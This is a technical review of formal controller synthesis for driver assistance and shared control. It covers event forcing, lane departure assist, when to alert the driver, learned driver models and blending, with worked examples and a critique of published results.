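Forcing an event is useful only if its consequences are safe. Suppose a lorry is following so closely that the harder braking needed at gap 1 would make the lorry hit the car, while gentler braking at gap 2 would not. Gap 1 is then a losing state, so the supervisor has to brake at gap 2, because holding there could lead to gap 1, and it has to forbid closing at gap 3. To handle such cases, Reniers and Cai's algorithm records every state in which it relies on forcing. If all the forcible events from one of these states turn out to be bad, it removes that state too.

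They prove that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists, and that forcing doesn't increase the algorithm's worst-case complexity. This complexity grows with the square of the number of states, so doubling the states can quadruple the computation.

Reniers and Cai demonstrate the method on small factory models, not vehicles. In one, two machines stand in line with room for one part between them. A conventional supervisor sometimes stops the first machine from starting, in case an uncontrollable event later leads to a forbidden state. The forcing supervisor lets the first machine start, because it can prevent that event by starting or repairing the second. A driver gains freedom in the same way, because a car that can brake at the last moment doesn't have to stop her from closing in earlier.

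In the theory, a forced event can rule out every other event, but applying one car's brakes does not stop the car ahead from braking. This difficulty is easy to miss in the factory setting. A vehicle model has to include the lead car's move after the forced one, as the table does. Some older theories include time and let a forced event pre-empt only the passage of time, which is closer to how emergency braking works.

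A car's sensors also miss things. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) study supervisors that cannot observe every event. Such a supervisor has to make the same forcing decision in any two situations it cannot tell apart. If fog prevents the sensors from distinguishing gap 1 from gap 2, the supervisor must brake at both, and the driver loses her right to hold at gap 2.

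Tong and Cai prove that when supervisors can only force events, there is generally no single most permissive one. There may be several, each of which allows something that another forbids, and combining them may break the guarantee. An algorithm therefore cannot decide by itself how much freedom the driver should keep, and the designer may have to choose which freedoms matter most. The results are theoretical. A car would need a supervisor that can also disable events, which Tong and Cai leave to future work.

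### Lane changes and safe stops

Researchers have applied these methods to driving for several years. Krook cites a 2018 article by Korssen and colleagues, on designing and implementing supervisors for driver assistance, among the case studies that show formal methods are useful for practical problems. His own work, which is especially informative because some of it went wrong, concerns self-driving cars, where the supervisor restricts other software instead of a human.

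An earlier team had used formal verification to find several faults in hand-written code that decided when a car could change lanes. One fault was very hard to fix by hand, so Krook and co-workers tried to synthesise a patch. The algorithm returned a supervisor that satisfied the specification, but it did so by limiting the inputs the code could receive rather than correcting the code's decisions. The three-cell supervisor would have done the same if it had prevented crashes by forbidding the lead car to brake.

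The cause was a model originally written for verification, which did not separate the lane-change code from its surroundings. Verification doesn't need that separation, but synthesis does, because the algorithm will use any action labelled controllable in the model, including actions the real software cannot control.

In another project, Krook and co-workers developed a planner to stop a vehicle safely at the side of the road if one of its subsystems failed. They first designed it by hand, checking it with formal verification as they went. They found no errors when they ran it in simulation and in a car, although neither set of tests was exhaustive.

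The engineers later synthesised the same planner with two tools, one based on supervisory control theory and the other on reactive synthesis. Their original specification covered only the properties that had seemed most important to verify. They had built the rest of the behaviour into the design without writing it down as requirements. Synthesis does not start from a hand-made design, so they had to add the missing requirements. When they inspected the results, they also found mistakes in their model and in how they had written the requirements.

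The two synthesised planners were similar, but the supervisor allowed everything the reactive controller did and more, as expected from maximal permissiveness. The car ran the hand-designed planner in the road tests, so those tests are not evidence for either synthesised planner.

### Overriding the driver only when necessary

In *Lane Departure Assist*, Hoehener, Huang and Del Vecchio applied the idea of a winning region to a human driver's steering. They worked out mathematically when a car can still stay in its lane, without using temporal logic or dividing the road into cells, and wrote software to check this condition while the car is moving.

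At each step, the software calculates where the driver's command would put the car a moment later. It then simulates two manoeuvres from that position, each as hard as the design allows: steering left to avoid the right-hand line, and steering right to avoid the left-hand one. If both would succeed, the software passes the driver's command through unchanged. If either would fail, the software carries out that manoeuvre immediately, while there is still room.

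Distance from the line alone would not be a reliable trigger, because a car that is already turning quickly may need hard left steering to avoid the right-hand line and then be unable to avoid the left-hand one. Hoehener and colleagues rule this out by limiting the speeds, steering angles and turning rates at which the system operates. When the driver switches the system on, it checks that the car is within those limits and not already heading for an unavoidable lane departure.

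In a computer simulation, a modelled driver drifted to the right. The software overrode the driver after 3.15 seconds, kept the car's centre of gravity within its limits and then handed back control. The guarantee requires a straight lane, an accurate model of the vehicle and a constant speed during each intervention. If the driver leaves the permitted speed range or steers beyond the permitted angle, the system switches itself off and the guarantee no longer applies.

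This design intervenes as rarely as its safety guarantee allows, but its interventions are abrupt. Because the software waits until the last safe moment, it then has to use the strongest steering it is allowed. A driver might prefer a light torque half a second earlier, even if it were sometimes unnecessary, and a proof of safety can't establish which approach drivers prefer.

### From cells to continuous motion

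Driving a real car takes a model with more than three cells. Suppose a model records the gap in metres up to 100, and the speeds of both cars in steps of 1 metre per second up to 40. It has 100 × 40 × 40 = 160,000 states. Adding one car in the next lane, with 100 possible positions and 40 speeds, multiplies that by 4,000, to 640 million. Engineers call this growth the state explosion problem. Tools can reduce it by handling large groups of states together, but Krook reports that one tool was close to its memory limit with two cars on a road only 100 steps long.

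Larger cells reduce the number of states but make the supervisor cruder. Krook points out that if each cell is 100 metres long, the car can never come within 100 metres of another. For the synthesised safe-stop planners, he and his co-workers treated all positions along a path as one state and recorded only whether the car was driving or stopped. The resulting planner doesn't depend on the length of the path, but its specification can no longer include a rule against driving past the end.

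Formulas offer a way to avoid cells altogether. In the lorry example, the car needs 14.1 metres to lose its closing speed of 15 metres per second. If the software can act only every 0.1 seconds, the gap may shrink by another 1.5 metres before its next chance to brake. It can therefore let the driver hold her speed only if

gap > closing speed × 0.1 + closing speed² / (2 × braking)

which is about 15.6 metres here. This one condition covers every combination of gap and closing speed, provided that the lorry keeps a constant speed.

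Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) compute conditions of this kind automatically in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*. A hybrid game combines discrete choices, such as whether to brake, with continuous motion described by differential equations. One player chooses for the controller and the other for the environment. In a simple example, the controller has to keep a position x above zero, while the environment decides how long x changes at velocity v. Before the environment's turn, the controller's winning region is x > 0 and v ≥ 0, because if v were negative, the environment could wait until x reached zero.

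The method attaches such a formula to every point in the game where a player has to choose. The controller may take any action that leads to a state where the next formula is true. The result is a control envelope, which is a family of safe controllers. An engineer, or a driver in shared control, can choose among them according to comfort or fuel use.

Kabra and colleagues prove that a most permissive set of formulas always exists, but those formulas can be too slow to evaluate while the car is moving. Their practical algorithm therefore searches for formulas that software can check quickly, even if they rule out some safe actions.

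## How can synthesis decide when to alert the driver?

A synthesis algorithm sometimes reports that no controller can satisfy the specification. The engineer can then relax the requirements or make the model less pessimistic. Another option is to let the automation drive while it can guarantee the specification and call the driver when it no longer can. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) shows how to compute such a system, including when it should alert the driver.

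Their system has an automatic controller, which drives, and an advisory controller, which only signals the driver to take over. The driver can take control at any time, and her commands then replace the automation's. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that simulated steer-by-wire) consider it unsafe for automation to override a driver, because a car's surroundings are hard to model fully.

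### Four criteria for an alert

They derived four criteria from a 2013 description of Level 3 automation by the US regulator NHTSA, in which the driver must be available for occasional control but has a comfortable amount of time to take over.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | The advisory controller relies on what has happened so far, including the other vehicles' latest move, and not on predictions |
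| Minimally intervening | The alerts minimise a cost that combines the chance of the traffic forcing a failure with the burden on the driver of taking over |
| Prescient | Each alert comes at least T steps before a failure-prone state, where T is the driver's response time |
| Conditionally correct | The car is never in a failure-prone state while the automation has control without an alert, and cannot reach one within T − 1 steps of an alert |

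Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If each step lasts half a second, T is 5 for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. The alert must then come at least five steps before a failure-prone state, and the automation must keep the car out of such states for the four steps after the alert.

### Choosing where to alert

If no controller can win the game from the previous section, the traffic has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. The algorithm turns it into a graph. Each node is a situation, and each arrow combines a move by the traffic with a reply the rules allow the car.

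Some nodes are dead ends because every reply would break a safety rule. Others form loops in which the car never does something the specification requires, such as reaching its exit. Both kinds are failure-prone. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single node, so the remaining arrows form no loops.

In the earlier example with cells of road, suppose the gap can now be up to five cells, and the lead car either keeps its speed or brakes hard, which shortens the gap by two cells. The automation always backs off by one cell, so each hard braking shrinks the gap by one cell overall. At gap 1, another hard braking causes a crash. The counterstrategy is for the lead car to brake hard at every step, and its graph is a line of nodes from gap 5 down to gap 1.

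The algorithm then removes arrows until no route leads from the start to a failure-prone node. Removing the arrow from gap 3 to gap 2 means assuming that the lead car never brakes hard at gap 3. Under that assumption, the algorithm can synthesise a safe automatic controller. The advisory controller monitors the lead car and alerts the driver as soon as that car brakes hard at gap 3.

To choose which arrows to remove, the algorithm gives each one a cost. An arrow that leads straight to a failure-prone node costs 1. Any other arrow costs

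penalty × steps to failure / number of moves open to the traffic

The designer sets the penalty. The number of steps stands for the burden on the driver, who has to drive for longer if she takes over earlier. Dividing by the number of moves gives the chance that the traffic makes this particular one, on the assumption that all its moves are equally likely. With a penalty of 0.2 and two moves open to the lead car, the costs are:

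| Alert if the lead car brakes hard at | Steps to the failure-prone node | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gap 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gap 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

The alert carries the smallest penalty at gap 3. If the driver needs three steps to respond, gaps 2 and 3 are too late, and the algorithm chooses gap 4. In a larger graph, many routes lead to failure and the algorithm has to block them all. It uses a standard method called minimum cut to find the set of arrows that does this with the smallest total penalty.

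The result is minimal only for these costs. Li and colleagues chose equal probabilities for simplicity, but real drivers brake hard much less often than every other step. Their method can use more realistic probabilities, which could move the alert. After the alert at gap 3, the lead car would have to brake hard two more times to cause a crash, so an alert doesn't mean that a crash is likely.

### Losing sight of the car ahead

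Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car, A, that must follow another car, B. They divided a two-lane road into numbered squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. In each step, A and a third car, C, can advance up to two squares, and B can advance one. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view. The specification requires A to keep B in sight, forbids two cars from occupying the same square, and forbids neighbouring cars from crossing each other's paths.

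At the start, A is on square 4 with B directly ahead on 6, while C is behind them in the other lane, on 1. Suppose B moves to 8 and C moves to 5. Whether A stays on 4 or advances to 6, C can block A's view of B in the next step. If A is on 6, for example, C can pull in ahead of it on 8. A can't move to 7 to see past C, because A would cross C's path.

With T set to 1, the algorithm produced three conditions for an alert, all about the first move from the starting position. The advisory controller calls the driver if B moves to 8 and C to 5, or if B stays on 6 and C moves to 3 or 5. When B has stayed on 6, C cannot yet force a failure in one step, so the driver may take over unnecessarily.

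### What the guarantee leaves to the driver

In this example T − 1 is zero, so the automation guarantees nothing after the alert sounds. A larger T would help, but the proof also assumes that the drive starts at least T steps from any failure-prone state. Cars B and C can create such a state with their first move, so the method cannot guarantee even two steps' warning from that starting position.

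Whatever the value of T, safety depends on the driver once that time has passed. Li and colleagues allow her behaviour to be "any arbitrary relation" between what she observes and what she does, so she may brake, accelerate or sleep through the alert. The proof holds in each case because it covers only the timing of the alert and the automation's behaviour until her response time runs out. The method also needs a single value of T, although takeover times vary widely.

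A designer could narrow this gap by synthesising a second controller, with a less demanding specification, for drivers who do not respond. In the car-following example, A could stop following B and stay where it is, which is safe because the model assumes that the other cars will not drive into it. Li and colleagues did not include such a fallback. They only sketched how the driver might hand control back, suggesting that the advisory controller signal when the automation can guarantee the specification again. They reported no tests with people. Sadigh returned to the method in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) and named combining it with models of the human operator as future work.

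### Drivers who ignore some advice

A simple driver model is the probability that the driver follows the system's advice. In the original three-cell example, the lead car's braking removes one cell from the gap. Suppose the lead car brakes in 20 per cent of steps and the system advises the driver to back off at gap 1. If she always complies, she never crashes, but if she ignores the advice 10 per cent of the time and holds her gap, she crashes after 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of alerts. Over 50 alerts, her chance of at least one crash is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

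An earlier alert gives her a second chance to respond. If the system also advises her to back off at gap 2, a crash within two steps requires her to ignore the advice twice and the lead car to brake twice. The probability is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent if each decision to ignore the advice is independent of the last. But a driver who misses the first alert because she is reading a message will probably miss the next one too. If she always misses both, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent. A synthesised guarantee could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if the driver model leaves out the reason she isn't responding.

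In *To Err is Human*, Girbal Eiras (2018) designed assistance for fully compliant drivers and, separately, for partially compliant ones on a two-lane motorway. The driver model uses ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought that includes limits such as memory decay. The simulated driver steers by watching a point 10 metres ahead and another further up the road, monitors other traffic, and decides when to change lane.

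Driving was safer and more efficient with the synthesised assistance than when the simulated driver drove alone. Earlier research had checked the driver model against real driving data, which gives it some support, but Girbal Eiras lists it as an open question in the field whether real data support models of this kind.

### Fatigue, workload and the worst case

Compliance and accuracy can also change during a journey. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models the skill, workload and fatigue of a person operating a surveillance drone. The automation chooses most of the route, while the operator points the camera, asks for another pass if the picture is poor, and chooses the road at some junctions. A journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, followed in 2016.

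They used a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. In one version, the operator gets a good picture 90 per cent of the time under low workload and 80 per cent under high workload. The two workloads are equally likely, so the average is 85 per cent. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both figures by 0.7, which lowers the average to 59.5 per cent and raises the expected number of attempts per good picture from about 1.2 to 1.7.

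The algorithm can then plan for a particular operator. The best route used eight units of fuel for an operator who always avoided dangerous airspace and five for one who was willing to fly through it. These plans are optimal if the probabilities are right, but Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They chose fictional numbers that followed general trends in research on human performance.

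They also tried dropping the probabilities for the operator's choice of road and treating her as an opponent in a game. This was too pessimistic, because the worst possible operator could send the drone round the same loop forever. To rule that out, they assumed she leaves the choice to the automation with a certain probability.

Driver alerts raise the same difficulty, because no one can prove that an alert will work if the driver may do anything in response. The designer has to either assume something about the driver's response or give the car a safe action that doesn't depend on it.

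### Keeping the driver attentive

*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) takes the first approach. In its example, the operator pays either full attention or none, and may or may not grant a request to take over, depending on her workload and attention. The method assumes the designer already has an accurate model of the operator.

Safe-SCAD, a project on shared control in automated driving, combines a driver model with a car that can stop by itself. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes its design for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. The UN regulation adopted in 2020 requires such a system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not take over. Stopping in a motorway lane is a last resort, so the project uses alerts and lower speeds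 to keep the driver ready to drive.

A neural network predicts whether, how soon and how well the driver would take over, based on her eye movements, heart rate and sweating, and on data from the car. The software uses these predictions and the car's speed to classify her as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A synthesised controller then chooses the alerts and the speed. If she becomes attentive, it switches the alerts off and returns the car to normal speed. Otherwise it chooses again at regular intervals, in case a different alert works better.

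Two alerts and two speeds give eight possible settings. The controller needs a rule for each current setting at each of the two lower levels of attentiveness, which makes 16 rules with eight options each. That gives 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers.

To compare them, Calinescu and colleagues model how quickly the driver moves between levels of attentiveness under each setting. If a change takes m seconds on average, the probability that it happens within t seconds is

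1 − e^(−t/m)

Suppose a semi-attentive driver takes 20 seconds on average to become attentive without an alert, and 5 seconds with a chime. If we ignore the chance that she becomes inattentive instead, the probability that she becomes attentive within 5 seconds is 22 per cent without the chime and 63 per cent with it.

The software can calculate each controller's expected risk, progress and nuisance to the driver over a journey. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the better candidates, searches for controllers that cannot improve on one of these measures without doing worse on another. The set it finds is a close approximation and may not be exact. For a four-hour drive, the search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer.

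The calculated values are averages, so they do not guarantee that a particular driver will respond to a particular alert. They also depend on how quickly drivers lose and regain attention, which Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to estimate. They found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. Their model also keeps no record of past alerts, so repeated alerts do not become less effective. A designer would have to add alarm fatigue to the model.

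Calinescu and colleagues planned to test the full system in a driving simulator but had not yet done so. If the driver model is wrong, the alerts may annoy the driver or the car may stop more often than necessary. Such errors are less dangerous here than in Li and colleagues' system, because the car can still stop if the driver doesn't respond.

### Blending with a proved safety bound

Blending can change the vehicle's motion without waiting for the person to respond to an alert. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, studied a simulated wheelchair crossing a room in which a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about. They represent the user's behaviour as a probability for each move in each situation, and synthesise similar probabilities for the automation. The blend is

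P_blend(move) = b × P_user(move) + (1 − b) × P_automation(move)

Here b is the user's share of authority, which can differ between situations. If b is 0.7 and the user would move towards the cleaner with probability 0.8, but the automation never would, the blended probability of that move is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

In the earlier example of a broken-down car, where the driver steers left and the automation steers right, equal weights would make the software choose each direction half the time. It would never average the two steering angles and drive straight ahead. But it might choose left at one moment and right at the next, so the blend has to be safe over a whole journey. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of reaching the target without a collision. They look for automation that keeps this probability at or above a required level while changing the user's behaviour as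 little as possible.

They collected commands from five people to estimate each person's usual behaviour. They then reported detailed results for one participant on an eight-by-eight grid, with a required probability of 0.7. The participant's own strategy had a 0.546 probability of reaching the target safely, compared with 0.906 for the automation and 0.747 for the blend. The blend changed the probability of each move by at most 0.27. When the same participant drove with blending switched on, the blend corrected most of the choices the participant made badly on purpose.

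This shows that a designer can limit risk while leaving a person considerable influence. However, a required probability of 0.7 allows three journeys in ten to fail, which would be unacceptable in a car. Adding a second moving obstacle also made the calculation too large for their computer. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues later developed a more efficient method and applied it to wheelchair and drone examples (*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, 2019).

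The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the user's behaviour. Jansen and colleagues calculate that 265 recorded commands are enough to estimate a person's probability of success to within 0.1, with 99 per cent confidence. But the blend exceeded its required probability by only 0.047, so an error of 0.1 in estimating the user's strategy could break the guarantee.

People may also come to rely on the automation, as drivers seemed to in the takeover experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A wheelchair user who did the same would no longer follow the strategy estimated from her earlier commands, so the proved bound would no longer apply to her.

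## How does a supervisor built on a learned driver model work?

Jansen and colleagues estimated a user's behaviour from the user's past commands. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software control a machine together), started from a simulated driver instead. A learning algorithm queried the simulation and summarised the driver's responses in a small finite-state machine. A synthesis tool then computed a supervisor for a car with this finite-state machine as its driver.

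In their test case, a car follows a lead vehicle whose speed varies on a single-lane road. The simulated driver chooses only the car's acceleration. The supervisor can accept that choice, issue a hint or make the car brake.

### The simulated driver

The driver model runs in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, which Girbal Eiras also used. ACT-R stores facts in memory and represents skills as if-then rules. Only one rule can fire at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds, so a simulated driver who is dialling a phone updates the steering and speed less often.

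The rule for choosing acceleration comes from Salvucci, in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture*, published in 2006:

Δa = k₁ × Δthw + k₂ × (thw − thw_desired) × Δt

Here thw is the time headway, Δthw is its change since the last update, Δt is the time since that update, and Δa is the change the driver makes to the acceleration. The k₁ term responds to the gap opening or closing, while the k₂ term moves the headway towards the one the driver wants.

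Salvucci set k₁ to 3, k₂ to 1 and the desired headway to 1 second. His model represents the pedals on a scale from −1, a fully pressed brake, to 1, a fully pressed accelerator. If the headway falls from 1.5 to 1.4 seconds in 0.15 seconds, the shortest time in which the model can update its controls, the pedal value changes by 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × (1.4 − 1.0) × 0.15 = −0.24. The driver eases off even though the gap is still longer than she wants. If the headway then stays at 1.4 seconds, each update adds 0.06, and she gradually closes the gap.

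Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe Salvucci's driver model, which they adapted, as validated, but there is little evidence for its speed control. Salvucci compared the model with 11 people in a driving simulator, and it matched their steering, lane position and gaze fairly well. He did not compare how the model and the people followed other vehicles, and he chose the three constants in the acceleration rule by informal observation.

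*Predicting the effects of cellular-phone dialing on driver performance* (Salvucci and Macuga, 2002) tested an earlier version of the model on speed control. Seven people followed a vehicle whose speed varied between 5 and 35 metres per second while they dialled a phone in four different ways. The model roughly predicted which ways of dialling would disturb people's speed most, but its speed errors were only about half as large as theirs. A supervisor designed around such a model could therefore be used with drivers who control their speed much less accurately than the model predicts.

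Salvucci and Macuga also raised the desired headway from 1 to 2 seconds, because drivers fall back when they expect to be busy. The right headway therefore depends on what the driver is doing, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not report which headway they used.

### Learning a small machine from a large simulation

A synthesis tool needs a driver model with a manageable number of states. Westphal, Podelski and co-workers had translated ACT-R models directly into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. Hajnorouzi and colleagues consider such translations precise but too large for current synthesis algorithms, so they learned a simpler machine by observing how the simulation responds.

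They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It builds a table of responses to short sequences of inputs. If two sequences lead to the same responses to everything tried afterwards, the algorithm assumes that both sequences leave the driver in the same state.

Suppose a driver brakes only when the headway has been short twice in a row. The algorithm can feed her two inputs, "short" and "long", and starts with this table:

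| Inputs so far | Response if the next is short | Response if the next is long |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Short | Brake | Nothing |
| Long | Nothing | Nothing |
| Short, short | Brake | Nothing |
| Short, long | Nothing | Nothing |

The table has only two different rows of responses, so the algorithm proposes a machine with two states, one for when the last headway was short and one for all other cases. It then tests this machine against the driver. If their responses differ, it adds the sequence that exposed the difference to the table and proposes a new machine.

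The tests matter because the table can lead to a wrong model. If the driver brakes only after three short headways in a row, the responses recorded after one short headway are the same as those after no input. The algorithm would treat the two cases as one state and propose a model of a driver who never brakes. A random test of three inputs has a one in eight chance of exposing the mistake. If there are four possible inputs and the response depends on a particular sequence of six, the chance falls to one in 4,096.

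Hajnorouzi and colleagues used random tests of this kind, so the learned machine may lack some of the simulated driver's rarer responses. But the algorithm can try situations that seldom occur in recordings of real driving, which is mainly why they chose it.

The inputs were four levels of time headway, and each output combined an acceleration with the list of ACT-R rules that had fired. The resulting machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

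The published part of the table shows why the machine needs more than one state. At the start, headway levels 1 and 2 both produce an acceleration of 0. If level 2 follows level 1, the driver accelerates at 2, and if level 1 follows level 2, she brakes at 3. When the same level repeats, she keeps her previous acceleration in every case that can be checked from the published entries.

Some of her responses are harder to explain. When the level returns to 1 after the sequence 1, 1, 2, she brakes at 2, but when it returns to 1 after the sequence 1, 2, she accelerates at 2. If higher levels mean longer headways, as the other responses suggest, then in the second case she speeds up while the gap in seconds is shrinking.

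The learned machine is also deterministic, so it gives a single response to each sequence of headways. ACT-R can simulate variation between drivers and random variation in one driver's choices, but this machine contains neither. *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues, 2024) had proposed learning from a fleet of slightly different driver models, but the 2025 study used only one.

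L* does not learn timing, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues added it by hand, using ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle. Each response in the published table involves four or five rules, which would take at least 200 milliseconds at one rule per cycle. If the learned machine responds within a single cycle, it reacts faster than the simulation it came from. Salvucci's model also needs 0.7 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake.

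### Three modes and their guards

The supervisor has three modes. In nominal mode, it accepts the driver's acceleration unchanged. In advisory mode, it issues a hint that prompts the driver to check the headway again before finalising her choice. In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes the car.

Guards, the conditions for changing mode, depend on time headway and time to collision (ttc):

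| Guard | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RiskWarn | thw < thw_warn or ttc < ttc_warn | Issue a hint |
| RiskFilter | thw < thw_min or ttc < ttc_min | Intervene |
| SafeNow | thw ≥ thw_safe and ttc ≥ ttc_safe | Return to a lower mode |

At each step, the supervisor predicts whether the driver's chosen acceleration would break a limit one or two steps later. Hajnorouzi and colleagues give a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds as example thresholds, but do not say which guards use them.

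The driver in the earlier example is doing 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a lorry doing 15. Her headway of 1.5 seconds and time to collision of 3 seconds meet both example thresholds. If she holds her speed for half a second, the gap shrinks to 37.5 metres and the headway to 1.25 seconds. The supervisor would then issue a hint or brake, depending on which guard uses the value of 1.5.

The headway threshold could also cause problems with Salvucci's original driver model, which targets a headway of 1 second. Behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 30 metres per second, the model would close the gap to 30 metres and keep triggering the supervisor even when nothing unusual was happening.

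During an intervention, the supervisor limits the acceleration to between −3 and −1. A driver who asks for +2 gets −1, one who asks for −2 gets −2, and one who asks for −5 gets −3. Reducing a −5 request to −3 would be a serious flaw in a real car, because it would weaken the driver's emergency braking. The problem may never arise in the simulation, since the hardest braking in the published examples is −3.

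Hajnorouzi and colleagues call this emergency braking, but it is gentle if the units are metres per second squared. In the lorry example, the car is closing on the lorry at 15 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to match the lorry's speed, so it could avoid a collision if it started braking 45 metres away. At 1 metre per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres and would hit the lorry. A driver who is still accelerating gets the weaker braking, although she needs help most.

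### The game and its specification

To compute the supervisor's strategy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues used UPPAAL, a tool for analysing timed automata and solving games between them. They combined six components:

- Driver is the learned machine with timing added.
- Lead moves the vehicle ahead according to a speed profile fixed in advance.
- Follow moves the car, using either the driver's acceleration or the supervisor's.
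- SensorError disturbs the measured headway.
- SimCtrl keeps the other components in step.
- Control contains the supervisor's three modes.

The supervisor chooses the transitions in Control, and its opponent determines everything else. This is a safety game like the three-cell example, but the opponent has less freedom. In that example, the driver could make any move the supervisor allowed, and the lead car could brake at the worst moment. Here, the driver has one response to each history of headways and the lead vehicle follows its fixed profile, so sensor error seems to be the main thing that can still vary.

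That makes the guarantee easier to achieve but narrower. The supervisor might keep the car safe behind this lead vehicle but be unable to stop it in time behind one that brakes harder.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues list three objectives. The follower must never overtake the lead vehicle, it should be able to reach its destination, and the supervisor should intervene only when there is a hazard. They then give UPPAAL one formula:

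control: A[ ¬(follow_pos ≥ lead_pos) W (follow_pos ≥ DEST) ]

The word "control" is the instruction for the tool to find a strategy, and A means that the condition must hold in every possible run. W stands for "weak until", so the follower must stay behind the lead vehicle until it reaches the destination, or forever if it never gets there.

This formula expresses only the rule against overtaking, although Hajnorouzi and colleagues state that the three objectives together yield it. A car that brakes to a halt and stays there satisfies the formula, provided the lead vehicle does not reverse into the car. The formula also does not limit unnecessary interventions, so any restraint has to come from the guards the designers wrote.

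The formula doesn't include headway or time to collision either, so the proof doesn't show that the supervisor keeps the headway above 1.5 seconds or the time to collision above 2 seconds. On a single-lane road, overtaking means driving through the vehicle ahead, so the rule against overtaking is in effect a rule against collisions. However, a follower one metre behind the lead vehicle's position satisfies it at any speed, even though the cars would already have collided if both positions mark the front bumper.

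### Checking the published trace

UPPAAL found a winning strategy, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues published seven rows of data from simulations of it. The last column of the table below compares each row with the policy they stated.

| Lead position | Follower position | Headway | Mode | Driver's acceleration | Applied acceleration | Fits the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 158 | 3 | Intervention | 2 | −1 | Yes |
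| 180 | 165 | 2 | Nominal to advisory | −3 | 1 | Unclear |
| 188 | 175 | 2 | Nominal | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 204 | 182 | 4 | Nominal | −2 | 1 | No |
| 204 | 189 | 0 | Intervention | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| 212 | 200 | 1 | Advisory to intervention | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 220 | 198 | 2 | Nominal | 0 | 1 | No |

The supervisor limits the acceleration as described. When the lead vehicle is at 172, the driver requests an acceleration of +2, and the supervisor replaces it with −1, the closest value it allows. It makes the same replacement when the headway is 0, and when the headway is 1 it replaces a requested acceleration of 0 with −1.

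Two of the nominal rows contradict the policy, under which the applied acceleration equals the driver's. With the follower at 182, the driver brakes at 2 but the car accelerates at 1. With the follower at 198, she asks for no acceleration but the car again accelerates at 1. The table lists the supervisor's action in both rows as "Safe, no action". Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Only the row with the follower at 175 shows nominal mode working as stated.

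The row in which the supervisor issues a hint is harder to judge. The driver brakes at 3 and the car accelerates at 1, but the policy for advisory mode specifies only the hint, not which acceleration applies once the driver has reconsidered.

The table omits time to collision, so a reader cannot fully check the changes of mode either. For example, the supervisor intervenes at a headway of 3 but stays in nominal mode at a headway of 2. A short time to collision could justify the intervention.

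The follower also moves back from 200 to 198 in the last two rows, while the lead vehicle moves forward. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe the rows as representative segments, so the rows may not be consecutive. If they aren't, they cannot show how one decision led to the next.

The follower is behind the lead vehicle in all seven rows, with a smallest gap of 12, so the trace agrees with the formula that UPPAAL checked. But the headways of 0 and 1 are below the example threshold of 1.5 seconds, so the trace does not support a guarantee about headway. The nominal rows also need an explanation before anyone relies on the trace as evidence that the driver keeps full authority in nominal mode.

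### How much the driver model contributes

The guards use the headway, the time to collision and a short prediction based on the driver's chosen acceleration, but not the driver's state. If one driver is watching the road and another is reading a message, the supervisor treats them identically as long as they have the same gap, speed and acceleration. The Safe-SCAD design in the previous section, by contrast, adjusts its alerts to the driver's attentiveness.

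The learned machine also has no input for a hint. Its 52 transitions are its 13 states multiplied by the four headway levels. Unless Hajnorouzi and colleagues added a response to hints by hand when they built the game, a hint cannot change what the modelled driver does. Without that response, the game would include an advisory mode but would not test whether advice works.

Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, had included such a response in a model based on Salvucci's driver. They built a Markov decision process by hand for a two-lane motorway and gave the driver a responsiveness γ, from 0 for someone who ignores every suggestion to 1 for someone who follows them all. If the system suggests changing lane, and she would have done so anyway with probability p, then

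P(change lane) = γ + (1 − γ) × p

With γ at 0.8 and p at 0.3, the driver changes lanes with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. An engineer can lower γ to see how much protection remains.

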